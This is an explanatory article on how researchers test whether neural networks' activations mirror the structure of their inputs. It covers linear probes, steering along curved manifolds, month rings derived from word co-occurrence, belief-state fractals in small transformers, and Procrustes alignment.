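# Representation geometry as a test of whether neural networks track the structure of their inputs

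## What it means for a network to track a factor of its inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers and computes a new list, the next layer computes another list from that one, and so on until the last layer produces the output, which might be a picture or a probability for every possible next word.

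An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. We can treat this list as a point. Two numbers fix a point on a map, three fix a point in a room, and 64 fix a point in a 64-dimensional space, which nobody can picture but where distance and direction work as usual. Training produces these lists without labeling their entries, so a researcher who wants to know whether a network has picked up some fact about its inputs has to work it out from where the points lie. Representation geometry is the study of how the points are arranged. In its basic experiment, a researcher changes one thing about the input, such as a car's position along a road in a picture, keeps everything else the same, and looks at the shape that the points trace. Comparing that shape with the shape of the road shows how well the network has captured the road.

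### From the world to an activation

The things in the world that help produce an input are its generative factors: the position of an object in a photograph, the month named in a question, the angle of a robot's wrist. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an October 2026 study of networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, sets out the path from factor to activation in two steps:

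z → x = g(z) → a = f(x)

Here z is the full list of factors, g is whatever turns them into an input x (a camera, a simulator, a person writing a sentence), and f is the network up to the chosen layer, which turns x into the activation a. The network never has access to z. Information about a factor can be lost in g, as when one object hides another from the camera, or in f, if training did not favor keeping it. We therefore need experiments to find out whether the activation still contains information about a given factor.

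The robot-policy study splits that experiment in two. It first asks whether anyone can recover the factor from the activation. Take a class V of readouts, meaning functions that turn an activation into a guess at the factor's value, and a tolerance ε. Factor i is realized in a, relative to V and ε, if

inf E[ d(γ(a), zᵢ) ] ≤ ε, over all readouts γ in V

where d measures how far the guess is from the true value and E averages over the states that the world produces. In words, the best readout in the class has an average error of at most ε.

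The class of readouts matters because a sufficiently elaborate readout can compute a factor that the network has not computed. Researchers therefore usually choose the simplest class, γ(a) = Wa + b, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight, sums the results, and adds a constant. A linear probe is a function of this form fitted to activations whose true factor values are known. A factor is linearly readable if a linear probe recovers it within the stated error.

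Even after the class of probes is fixed, whether a network counts as tracking a factor can depend on how the researcher describes that factor. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues probed a network that had learned Othello from records of games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours") reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but the conversion reverses with every move, so a linear function cannot perform it.

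The study's other definition concerns layout. Fix all the other factors at some values c, let factor i run through its values v, and record the average activation at each:

φ(v; c) = E[ a | zᵢ = v, other factors = c ]

The factor's realized geometry in the context c is the map φ together with the set of points φ passes through. This set is two points for a gripper that is either open or shut, and a curve for a distance.

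### Why a good reading says little about shape

An example from the study's appendix shows how much the two ideas can differ. Suppose a factor t produces the activation (t, cos t, sin t). A probe that reads off the first entry recovers t exactly, but the activations trace a helix.

The activations for t = 0 and t = 2π are (0, 1, 0) and (6.28, 1, 0), and their midpoint is (3.14, 1, 0). But the activation for t = π is (3.14, −1, 0), on the far side of the helix. The probe returns 3.14 for both points, so we could not tell from its accuracy that the midpoint corresponds to no value of t.

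A linear probe for a single number reads one direction of activation space. In 64 dimensions, the activations can vary freely in the other 63 without changing the reading, so a successful probe is weak evidence about their geometry. The geometry is a much better guide to what a probe can recover. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* proves that the geometry of a factor's embedding fully determines which functions of the factor a linear readout can produce. For instance, if the activations for an angle lie on a plain circle, a linear probe can recover the angle's sine and cosine but not the angle itself, because the angle has to jump somewhere on the way round and a linear function has no jumps.

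The gap matters most for changing an activation, as opposed to only reading it. Adding the same vector to every activation moves the factor correctly only if the realized geometry is straight, and on the helix the correct direction changes as t grows. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a displacement between two activations are different kinds of object, even when both are stored as lists of equal length. Suppose someone multiplies the second entry of every activation by ten and has the next layer divide it by ten again. The network's outputs do not change, but a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while a probe with weights (1, 1) now needs weights (1, 0.1) to give the same readings. The two vectors no longer point the same way, so there is no good reason to assume that the direction that reads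 a factor is also the one that moves it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much interpretability research assumes that representations have a particular shape. The linear representation hypothesis, in the wording Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. When a concept is present, the activation moves along that concept's direction, and it moves farther when there is more of the concept. The idea is older than the name, and in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the vectors a language model had learned for words, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender.

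If the hypothesis holds, the tools are easy to build. A linear probe finds the direction that represents a concept, and adding a multiple of that direction to the network's activations strengthens or weakens the concept. Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they strengthened it, the model wrote more about the bridge. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concluded that the evidence largely supports the hypothesis in many contexts.

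The linear representation hypothesis is hard to pin down. Lee and colleagues, who counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, discuss a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, and a weak version, that they represent some of them that way. The strong version has counterexamples. Certain recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion, and language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues propose limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. The resulting formula is nearly the same as the robot-policy study's definition of a linearly readable factor, and it has the same weakness, since the helix satisfies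 it with zero error.

Researchers disagree on whether circles refute the hypothesis. Yao and colleagues point out that "linear" need not mean one-dimensional, since a circle spans a plane and a plane is a linear object. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) goes further, reporting that ordered rings like that of the months emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional and linear. It also reports features that seem to store actual coordinates, which it treats as a possible exception. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means, which researchers do not need to settle to measure the ring. The other part affects how they interpret the ring, because if a ring can arise as a by-product of compression, finding one does not establish that the network calculates with it.

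### A car on a hill

An experiment on a small model illustrates this. It comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and also produced the robot-policy study and much of the other 2026 evidence on this subject, so it is worth looking closely at what the experiment measured. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presents the example for general readers, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

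In mountain car, an old control problem, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Here the network receives the current frame and one of three actions (push left, do nothing, push right), and only has to predict the next frame. The state consists of two factors, the car's position (from −1.2 at the left wall to 0.6) and its velocity. The simulator acts as g, drawing the state as a 128 by 128 pixel image in three colours, or nearly 50,000 numbers. The encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, acts as f and reduces these to 64 numbers. Later parts of the network combine those 64 numbers with the action and a running memory of earlier frames, and a decoder outputs the predicted change to the image.

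Wurgaft and colleagues ran the simulator for 100 episodes of partly random driving, passed every frame through the encoder, and labelled each activation with the car's true position. They divided the range of positions into 100 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. This curve is the realized geometry of position, or close to it. A strict version would hold velocity fixed, but these averages mix the velocities the car had in each bin.

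A linear probe recovers the car's position from the encoder's activations with an R² of about 0.95, so its guesses account for about 95 per cent of the variation in the true values. The probe's score doesn't show the shape of the curve that the activations form. Neighbouring positions stay next to each other all the way along the curve, but it bends round so that the activations for the car at the wall lie close to those for the car near the flag, at a position of about 0.4, on the opposite side of the valley. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to both scenes being visually distinctive.

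Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the network, which means they changed an activation while the network ran in order to change its output. They moved from the encoder's activation for position −0.4 to its activation for 0.4 in 20 steps, along two different routes, and ran the rest of the network from each step. One route followed the fitted curve, and its frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill through the positions in between.

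The other route was the straight line between the two activations, which is equivalent to adding a fixed vector. Along this route, the car looked blurred or seemed to be in several places at once, then jumped to the destination. As with the helix, this happened because points on the line are mixtures of two activations. In general, no image of the valley produces these points, so training never prepared the decoder for them. Goodfire adds that some straight routes cross another stretch of the curve, where the car jumps to the position that stretch represents. Over 30 pairs of endpoints, the straight routes were on average 2.22 units from the curve, compared with 0.20 for routes built to follow it. Wurgaft and colleagues report the same contrast for the days of the week in a language model.

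The evidence that the network uses the curve is weaker than the paper's figures suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues find a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along a second curve that represents the model's behaviour, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances between activations. In this experiment, though, they calculate "behaviour" from the encoder's activation, not from the predicted image. The closer an activation lies to the average for some position, the higher the probability they assign to that position. The 0.99 correlation therefore compares the activations with a function of those same activations.

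The reverse test has the same weakness. The search started from the straight line, looked for a path of activations that would produce a natural sequence of these probabilities, and ended 0.29 units from the curve. But a search that rewards being the right distance from points on the curve will find the curve regardless of how the decoder uses it.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe their pictures as frames decoded by the network itself. Such frames are evidence about whether the network uses the representation, but the paper shows them for only one journey and does not score them. The online demo is weaker evidence. According to Goodfire's caption, each frame is a blend of the frames belonging to the 20 nearest real activations, so a blurred car shows only that the path has moved away from real data. Nothing here suggests that the result is wrong. The toy model demonstration is plausible and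 rather striking, but a fully convincing version would measure where the car appears in the network's own predicted frames over many journeys.

### Three questions

The same three questions apply to any network and any factor.

Is the factor there? A readout answers this, provided the researcher states the class of readout and the error allowed.

Testing whether a representation has the right shape requires a prediction of that shape, and the obvious prediction can be wrong. According to the robot-policy study, the most compact code for a wrist's rotation would be a circle, but the study found an open arc for a robot whose wrist joint cannot complete a full turn.

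Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses it, and stress that a probe can only provide evidence about the first. To test whether the model uses the representation, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes to match.

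## Which shape the data should produce

A factor's ideal geometry is the shape that theory or the structure of the data predicts for it. The robot wrist example shows that the obvious guess can be wrong, so the prediction is useful for diagnosis only if it rests on more than intuition.

Goodfire informally explains how one could predict the shape. Months form a cycle, so writers tend to mention neighbouring months in similar contexts, and a network that learns to predict text efficiently stores neighbouring months close together. This explanation is plausible but too loose to determine whether the months should form a circle, an oval or something more crumpled.

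### Twelve months on a ring

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turn the idea into a calculation. They start with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word, using only how often pairs of words appear near each other. For two words i and j, the relevant quantity is

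M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the rate at which the two words appear within 16 words of each other, and P(i)P(j) is the rate we would expect if writers placed them independently. M is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that appear together more often than expected. Some of the same researchers had already shown that training such a model is approximately the same as choosing the lists so that their dot products, found by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, reproduce M. The table of M values therefore determines how the words are arranged.

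The symmetry in the paper's title is the assumption that M depends only on the gap between two months, so M is the same for December and January as for March and April. This holds fairly well in English Wikipedia, where M falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

Suppose for simplicity that the similarity halves with each month of separation, and count the routes in both directions round the year. January's similarity to itself is 1.000, and its similarities to months one to six steps away are 0.501, 0.251, 0.127, 0.066, 0.039 and 0.031. Each later month's row of the table holds the same numbers as the row above, shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant.

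To get from the table to positions, we need its eigenvectors, which are lists that the table merely rescales when it multiplies them. Number the months from 1 to 12 and give month j the value cos(30°·j), so that the values complete one wave in a year. Multiplying by the table replaces month j's value with a weighted sum over all the months, where C(r) is the similarity at a gap of r:

Σ C(r) cos(30°·j + 30°·r) = cos(30°·j) Σ C(r) cos(30°·r) − sin(30°·j) Σ C(r) sin(30°·r)

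The last sum is zero, because the similarity is the same three months ahead as three months back, while the sines have opposite signs. The sum before it does not depend on j, so the table multiplies every month's value by the same number, the eigenvalue:

1.000 + 2(0.501 × 0.866 + 0.251 × 0.5 + 0.127 × 0 − 0.066 × 0.5 − 0.039 × 0.866) − 0.031 ≈ 1.95

The same steps work for sin(30°·j), with the same eigenvalue. To get the right dot products, we scale each wave to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. This puts month j at (0.57 cos(30°·j), 0.57 sin(30°·j)), so the twelve months are equally spaced on a circle.

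Waves that complete two or more cycles in a year are also eigenvectors. A constant list is one too, but it moves all the months by the same amount, so it does not affect the shape. The remaining waves account for the months' spread around their average as follows.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cosine and sine) | 1.95 | 43% |
| 2 (cosine and sine) | 1.00 | 22% |
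| 3 (cosine and sine) | 0.60 | 13% |
| 4 (cosine and sine) | 0.43 | 10% |
| 5 (cosine and sine) | 0.35 | 8% |
| 6 (single wave) | 0.33 | 4% |

The circle is therefore the largest part of the predicted shape, but less than half of it. In the plane of the circle, neighbouring months are 0.30 apart and opposite months 1.14. With all the waves included, the distances are 1.00 and 1.39, so the ring is heavily crumpled. Adding one of the two-cycle waves bends the circle into a saddle, as Karkada and colleagues show in a three-dimensional plot. For similarities like these, the theory predicts that a plane will capture only about 40 per cent of the variation among months, so finding that figure is not evidence of a badly formed ring.

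Karkada and colleagues found the ring in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and also in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when they prompted it with "The month of the year is" and a month's name. The second result matters more, because the proof covers only word embeddings, but their comparison with the language model relies mostly on looking at plots side by side. The theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, and on Wikipedia about half of its eigenvalues are negative. They give a weaker assumption that allows for this, and report that the predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves are still accurate, while the overall scale is usually wrong.

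A word-embedding model is never trained to calculate which month comes five months after November, yet its vectors for the months still form a ring. This is further evidence that a ring alone does not show that a network calculates with it, although some networks do use similar rings for arithmetic.

### When the ring survives and when it bends

The ring does not come only from how often months appear near each other. When Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months and computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach", so each seasonal word gives a little information about where the months belong. The ring also appeared when they used just the twelve months and ten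 seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

They also argue that this works because, if N words depend on the season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary. The ideal geometry for a factor depends on everything in the data that varies with it, so a researcher who looks only at the twelve months would underestimate how stable the ring is.

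Real embeddings also depart from the ideal shape for reasons other than a faulty network. "May" is displaced because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they calculate the axes of their plots. In Gemma, it stays out of place when the prompt is just the month's name, but moves towards the ring, layer by layer, when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. Before researchers use a distortion in the ring as evidence of a defect, they therefore have to rule out that it accurately reflects the text.

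### Years do not wrap round

For historical years, similarity can still depend only on the gap between two years, but the range has two ends. The first year has neighbours on only one side, so its row in the similarity matrix is not a rotated copy of the others, and the waves above are no longer eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues solve this case exactly for similarities that fall exponentially with the gap. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range.

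If the range is rescaled so that the first year is at x = −1 and the last is at x = 1, the largest component is sin(k₁x), where k₁ solves k = π − arctan(σk) and σ measures how slowly similarity falls. For example, with σ = 1 and the years 1700 to 2020, similarity drops by a factor of about 2.7 over 160 years. Then k₁ is 2.03, and the second component is cos(3.29x) + 0.04. Before each component is scaled by its size, 1700 is at (−0.90, −0.95), 1860 is at (0, 1.04) and 2020 is at (0.90, −0.95), so the years form an arch.

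The ends of the arch curl inwards. The first component peaks at about 1984 and declines slightly afterwards. Because k₁ is always greater than π/2, some curling occurs whatever the value of σ. This curling is part of the correct shape, although in a network it might look like a failure to distinguish recent decades from earlier ones.

Smaller components add ripples to the arch, which help a linear probe because it can combine waves of several frequencies to approximate a straight line. The probe can then come much closer to the true value than it could on a plain circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values that wrap round, ten components are enough to keep the mean squared error below about 14 per cent of the variance. To see how the error falls as components are added, they fitted probes on half the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the rest.

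The curve for years also has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles cover the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others in the data. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because the model receives numbers one digit at a time.

### Distance along the curve

The calculation above needs a table of word counts, but Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the factor itself and ask what has to be true for its activations to share its geometry. They treat a factor as a metric space, meaning a set of possible values with a distance between any two. For years, the distance could be the number of years between them, and for dates, the number of days the shorter way round the calendar.

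Their first hypothesis is that each value of a factor has its own representation, which changes continuously with the value. The representation is the part of the activation that belongs to the factor, scaled to length one. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the values and their representations then have the same topology, so an interval becomes a curve with two ends and a cycle becomes a closed loop, however much either bends. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface of this kind a manifold.

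The second hypothesis concerns nearby values. The cosine similarity of two activations (the cosine of the angle between them) should be a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance between the values, at least when that distance d is small. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity. For small d that is

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number. A small step of length d in the factor therefore becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0)) × d in activation space. Every small step is stretched by the same constant, so the length of any path is too. The on-manifold distance between two activations, measured along the curve, is then proportional to the distance between the values, even if the curve weaves through many dimensions.

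Modell and colleagues tested this on colour names and calendar dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They isolated the years with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They estimated distance along the manifold by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links.

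For dates, the estimated distances had a correlation of 0.97 with distances round the calendar. The colours fitted a wheel of hues, though less convincingly. The years appeared in almost perfect order along their curve (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year by the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and the correlation with on-manifold distance rose to 0.99. On that scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

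A logarithmic scale is reasonable for a model whose training text contains more about the recent past. But the researchers chose it after the plain scale had failed on the same hundred years, so the 0.99 correlation is weaker support than one predicted in advance. The logarithmic scale also fits poorly with the calculation by Karkada and colleagues, which assumes that no year is special. Differences in the models and training text could explain the disagreement, but even a factor as simple as the year doesn't yet have one ideal geometry.

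The two theories also conflict over how similarity falls at small gaps. If it falls exponentially with the gap d, then for small gaps it drops in proportion to d, whereas the theory of Modell and colleagues requires a drop in proportion to d². In the twelve-month example, months one step apart are 1.00 apart in activation space and months two steps apart are only 1.22 apart, so distance does not grow evenly with the gap. Keeping only the slowest waves removes this problem because they are smooth. That may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project onto a few dimensions before the distances matched. They report that the discarded dimensions often contained clear structure too, and suggest that similarity in the model is richer than in the simple spaces they compared it with.

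The method also depends on accurate nearest-neighbour links. One false link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can ruin the estimated distances, so the researchers often had to remove links by hand.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A network that predicts a sequence often needs to track something it cannot observe. If we know exactly how the sequence is generated, we can calculate what the best possible predictor would have to track and where each input should be placed. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this for data from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with a few internal states. At each step, the process moves to a new state and emits a symbol, and an observer receives only the symbols.

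The best an observer can do is to hold a probability for each hidden state and revise these probabilities after every symbol. Write the probabilities as a row η, the belief state. For each symbol x there is a table T⁽ˣ⁾ whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

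where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the sum of the entries above it. This makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and emits A, B or C. Its table for A is

| From state | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

An observer who has seen nothing assigns probability ⅓ to each state. After an A, the first entry of η T⁽ᴬ⁾ is ⅓ × (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425) = 0.283, and the other two are ⅓ × 0.075 = 0.025 each. The three entries add up to 0.333, the probability of seeing an A. Dividing by it gives a new belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), so the observer is now fairly sure the process is in state 1. If a B follows, the same calculation with the table for B gives a belief of (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

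Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief for every possible sequence of symbols produces a fractal, because the same three update rules apply repeatedly to their own results. The shape would be hard to guess without doing the calculation, which makes it a demanding prediction.

Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. They recorded its residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to, which is a list of 64 numbers in this network. They knew the correct belief b for every input, and they used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that bring Wa + c as close as possible to b, where a is the activation. The mean squared error was about 0.0004,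 and when they plotted Wa + c for every activation, the fractal appeared.

A regression with this many weights could map activations onto any figure, so they ran controls. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs among inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and plotted the rest, the fractal still appeared. It also emerged gradually during training.

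Mess3 is nevertheless a weak test of whether the network represents the hidden state. From the table, the probability that the next symbol is an A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the belief in state 1, and B and C follow the same pattern. The next-symbol probabilities are therefore a shrunken copy of the belief triangle, so a network that learned only those probabilities would contain the fractal too.

Their other process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit, so distances between beliefs differ from distances between next-bit predictions. In the trained network, distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). This is the better evidence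 that the network retained distinctions it would need only to predict later bits.

Shai and colleagues could not recover the figure from any single layer, only from the activations of all the layers joined into one vector. They expected the last layer to drop distinctions that don't affect the next bit. But the joined vector also gives the regression several times as many numbers to work with, and the controls they describe are for Mess3, a different process. A transformer can also predict this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, since someone has built one by hand that does.

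Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network performs the update above. Their networks were also tiny, and the approach is hard to scale. In Othello or chess, the position determines everything about the possible futures, so the board is the belief state. This is consistent with the Othello network that represents stones as "mine" and "yours". But the equivalent of the triangle, with one corner for every possible position, would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has, so a network would have to store it in some compressed form that the theory doesn't specify.

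### Several factors at once

An observer can compress beliefs about unrelated things by storing them separately. Suppose the observer has a belief about how likely each of two unrelated coins is to show heads. A joint representation stores a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three free numbers. A factored representation stores one probability per coin, which takes two. The saving grows quickly with more factors, and for five factors with three states each, the joint representation needs 242 dimensions while the factored one needs 10.

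Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of the two a network learns. They ran five processes at once, three copies of Mess3 and two of another process whose belief also has two free numbers. At each step they merged the five processes' symbols into one token, numbered from 0 to 431. Nothing in the training data indicated that a token such as 347 stood for a combination of five symbols.

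At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The number later settled at 11, close to the 10 predicted for a factored representation and far below the 135 predicted for a joint one. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint representation. The stronger evidence comes from networks with 480 dimensions, which had enough room for one but behaved in much the same way.

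The theory also requires the factors to occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning that every direction in one factor's subspace is at right angles to every direction in another's, so changing one factor does not change the others' coordinates. To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied that factor's symbols while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions the activations moved in. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped slightly. The theory assigns two directions to each factor, and the overlap between pairs of factors fell sharply during training only for each factor's two largest directions.

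Separating the factors loses nothing, even when they are related, if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the observer has seen the token, it can update each factor without the others. If the belief is a product η₁ ⊗ η₂ (every probability in the first list times every probability in the second) and the table for each token is a product in the same sense, the updated belief is also a product. A chain in which each process depended on the ones before it met this condition, and the network separated those factors too.

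Noise breaks the condition. For example, suppose two hidden coins are equally likely to show heads or tails, and a message reports both correctly half the time and is random the other half. After the message "heads, heads", the probability that both coins show heads is 0.625. Each coin separately shows heads with probability 0.75, but multiplying these probabilities gives only 0.5625, because it ignores that the message is probably right about both coins or wrong about both.

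Shai and colleagues introduced correlations between the factors by replacing a share ε of the training tokens with random ones. At ε = 0.2 the network stayed close to the number of dimensions a factored representation needs, even though this made it somewhat less accurate. At higher noise levels it dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then spread into more as it learned the correlations. The network therefore stops representing the factors separately when the correlations between them carry enough information and training lasts long enough for it to learn them.

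They interpret the early drop as an inherent preference for factoring. It may instead occur because networks learn the strongest and simplest regularities first, and here those belong to the separate factors. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time, gave more mixed results. They contained all five belief figures, but the boundary at ten dimensions blurred in larger networks.

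An overlap between two factors' subspaces could therefore be a fault, or it could reflect a real correlation that the network has learned.

### Factors without an agreed shape

The shape is easier to predict for months, dates and small artificial processes than for colour. A researcher could reasonably expect colours to form a wheel of hues, a line of wavelengths, or a solid with separate axes for red, green and blue. Modell and colleagues found the wheel, but only after removing pale and very bright colours from their list. They doubt that there is an obvious measure of distance between emotions, and suggest learning one from data, though they do not know how to make it interpretable to people.

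For nested categories, such as dog within mammal within animal, distance is easy to define by counting steps up and down the tree. Other researchers have found regular geometric patterns for such categories in language models, but Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not explain them. Nobody can write down the hidden process that generates ordinary language as a whole, so nobody can calculate the correct belief states to compare with a network's activations.

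Some shapes are found before anyone has predicted them. Goodfire describes a curve that an automated search found in a language model. Words that rhyme perfectly with "-ore", such as "door", are at one end, near-rhymes like "car" are further along, and "wire" is at the far end. The ordering makes sense, but the researchers recognized it after the search had found the curve. Without an independent prediction of how far "car" should be from "door", nobody can tell whether a word is in the wrong place.

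## How the shape of activations is measured

Suppose theory predicts that a language model represents the months as twelve points on a ring in a plane, and a researcher wants to know how closely the model matches this. The model produces thousands of activations, each a list of several thousand numbers, and the month accounts for only a small part of each activation. The researcher has to reduce these activations to twelve points to compare with the prediction, and some common ways of doing this will produce a ring whether or not the model has one.

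### Choosing the inputs

The cleanest inputs vary only one factor. For a language model, researchers can write a template and change one word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for factors including ages, temperatures, days and colours, and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In a simulator, researchers can move objects directly. For *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, researchers teleported a robot arm through a series of positions and recorded the network's activations after each jump.

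Such a sweep can put the network in situations it rarely meets, and a shape that appears under one template may result from the template itself. The alternative is to collect naturally occurring inputs, label each with its factor value, and average the activations for each value. This isolates the factor only if the other factors vary independently of it, and they usually don't. December sentences mention snow more often than June sentences do, so the average December activation partly reflects snow, no matter how many sentences are collected.

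### Finding the right few dimensions

The researcher then averages the activations for each value, which gives one centroid per month, and subtracts the mean of the centroids to center the shape on zero. Twelve centroids span at most eleven dimensions, however many dimensions the activations have, and the predicted ring needs only two. Researchers usually choose these two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Running PCA on the centroids helps because the largest differences between individual activations usually come from something other than the month, such as the topic of the sentence.

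A probe can also find the subspace. In the robot-policy study, researchers fitted linear probes for the arm's x, y and z coordinates and raised the probe's rank, which is the number of independent directions it reads. On simulated houses not used for fitting, R² rose sharply up to rank 3, where it reached 0.92, and then stopped improving. The researchers concluded that three dimensions are necessary and sufficient.

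The score had to level off at rank three, because a linear map that outputs three numbers cannot have a higher rank. The rise up to that point is informative, because a network that recorded only two of the coordinates would have levelled off at rank two.

### Laying the points over the prediction

The measured points may have the right shape but the wrong orientation, because nothing in training determines the direction in which January should lie. Procrustes alignment removes this difference by centring both sets of points on zero, then finding the rotation or reflection that minimises the sum of squared distances between matching points. Some researchers also allow a change of size. The mismatch that remains is the residual.

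In a plane, if the ideal points are (x, y) and the measured points are (x′, y′), the best rotation turns the ideal shape by an angle θ, where

tan θ = Σ(x y′ − y x′) / Σ(x x′ + y y′)

Suppose a factor has six values that should lie 60° apart on a circle of radius 1. Five are exactly where they should be, but the one that belongs at (1, 0) is at (1, 0.6). Before any alignment, the sum of squared errors is 0.6² = 0.36.

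The centre of the measured points is (0, 0.1), and subtracting it lowers the sum to 0.30. For the rotation, only the faulty point contributes to the numerator (1 × 0.6), and the denominator is 6, so tan θ is 0.1 and θ is 5.7°. Turning the ideal circle by that angle lowers the sum to 0.24. Both steps lower the sum by moving the ideal circle towards the faulty point, so the five correct points no longer match it exactly.

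| Ideal angle | Measured point | Residual, fitted to all six | Residual, fitted without the 0° point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60° | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.17 | 0 |
| 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 240° | (−0.50, −0.87) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 300° | (0.50, −0.87) | 0.18 | 0 |

In the last column, the researcher fits the alignment to the other five points and then applies it to all six, which shows the faulty point's full displacement. Someone who does not know which point is at fault can leave out each one in turn and see which omission lets the other five fit closely. The total residual can hide such a fault. Here it is about 4 per cent of the points' total squared distance from their centre, which suggests an excellent ring even though one of the six points is badly misplaced.

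### Noise, bending and distance

Whether a displacement of 0.6 matters depends on how widely activations spread around their centroids. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and each centroid averages 100 of them, the centroid's standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1 in each direction. The typical error in the plane is then about 0.14, so a displacement of 0.6 is clearly larger than the error, but one of 0.15 would not be.

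The same noise distorts distances more in the full space. With 4,096 dimensions, two centroids with the same true position would lie about √(2 × 4,096 / 100) ≈ 9 units apart through noise alone. One remedy is to split the inputs into two halves and compute the difference between the two centroids in each half. The dot product of the two differences estimates the squared distance without this inflation, because the noise in the two halves is independent and averages out.

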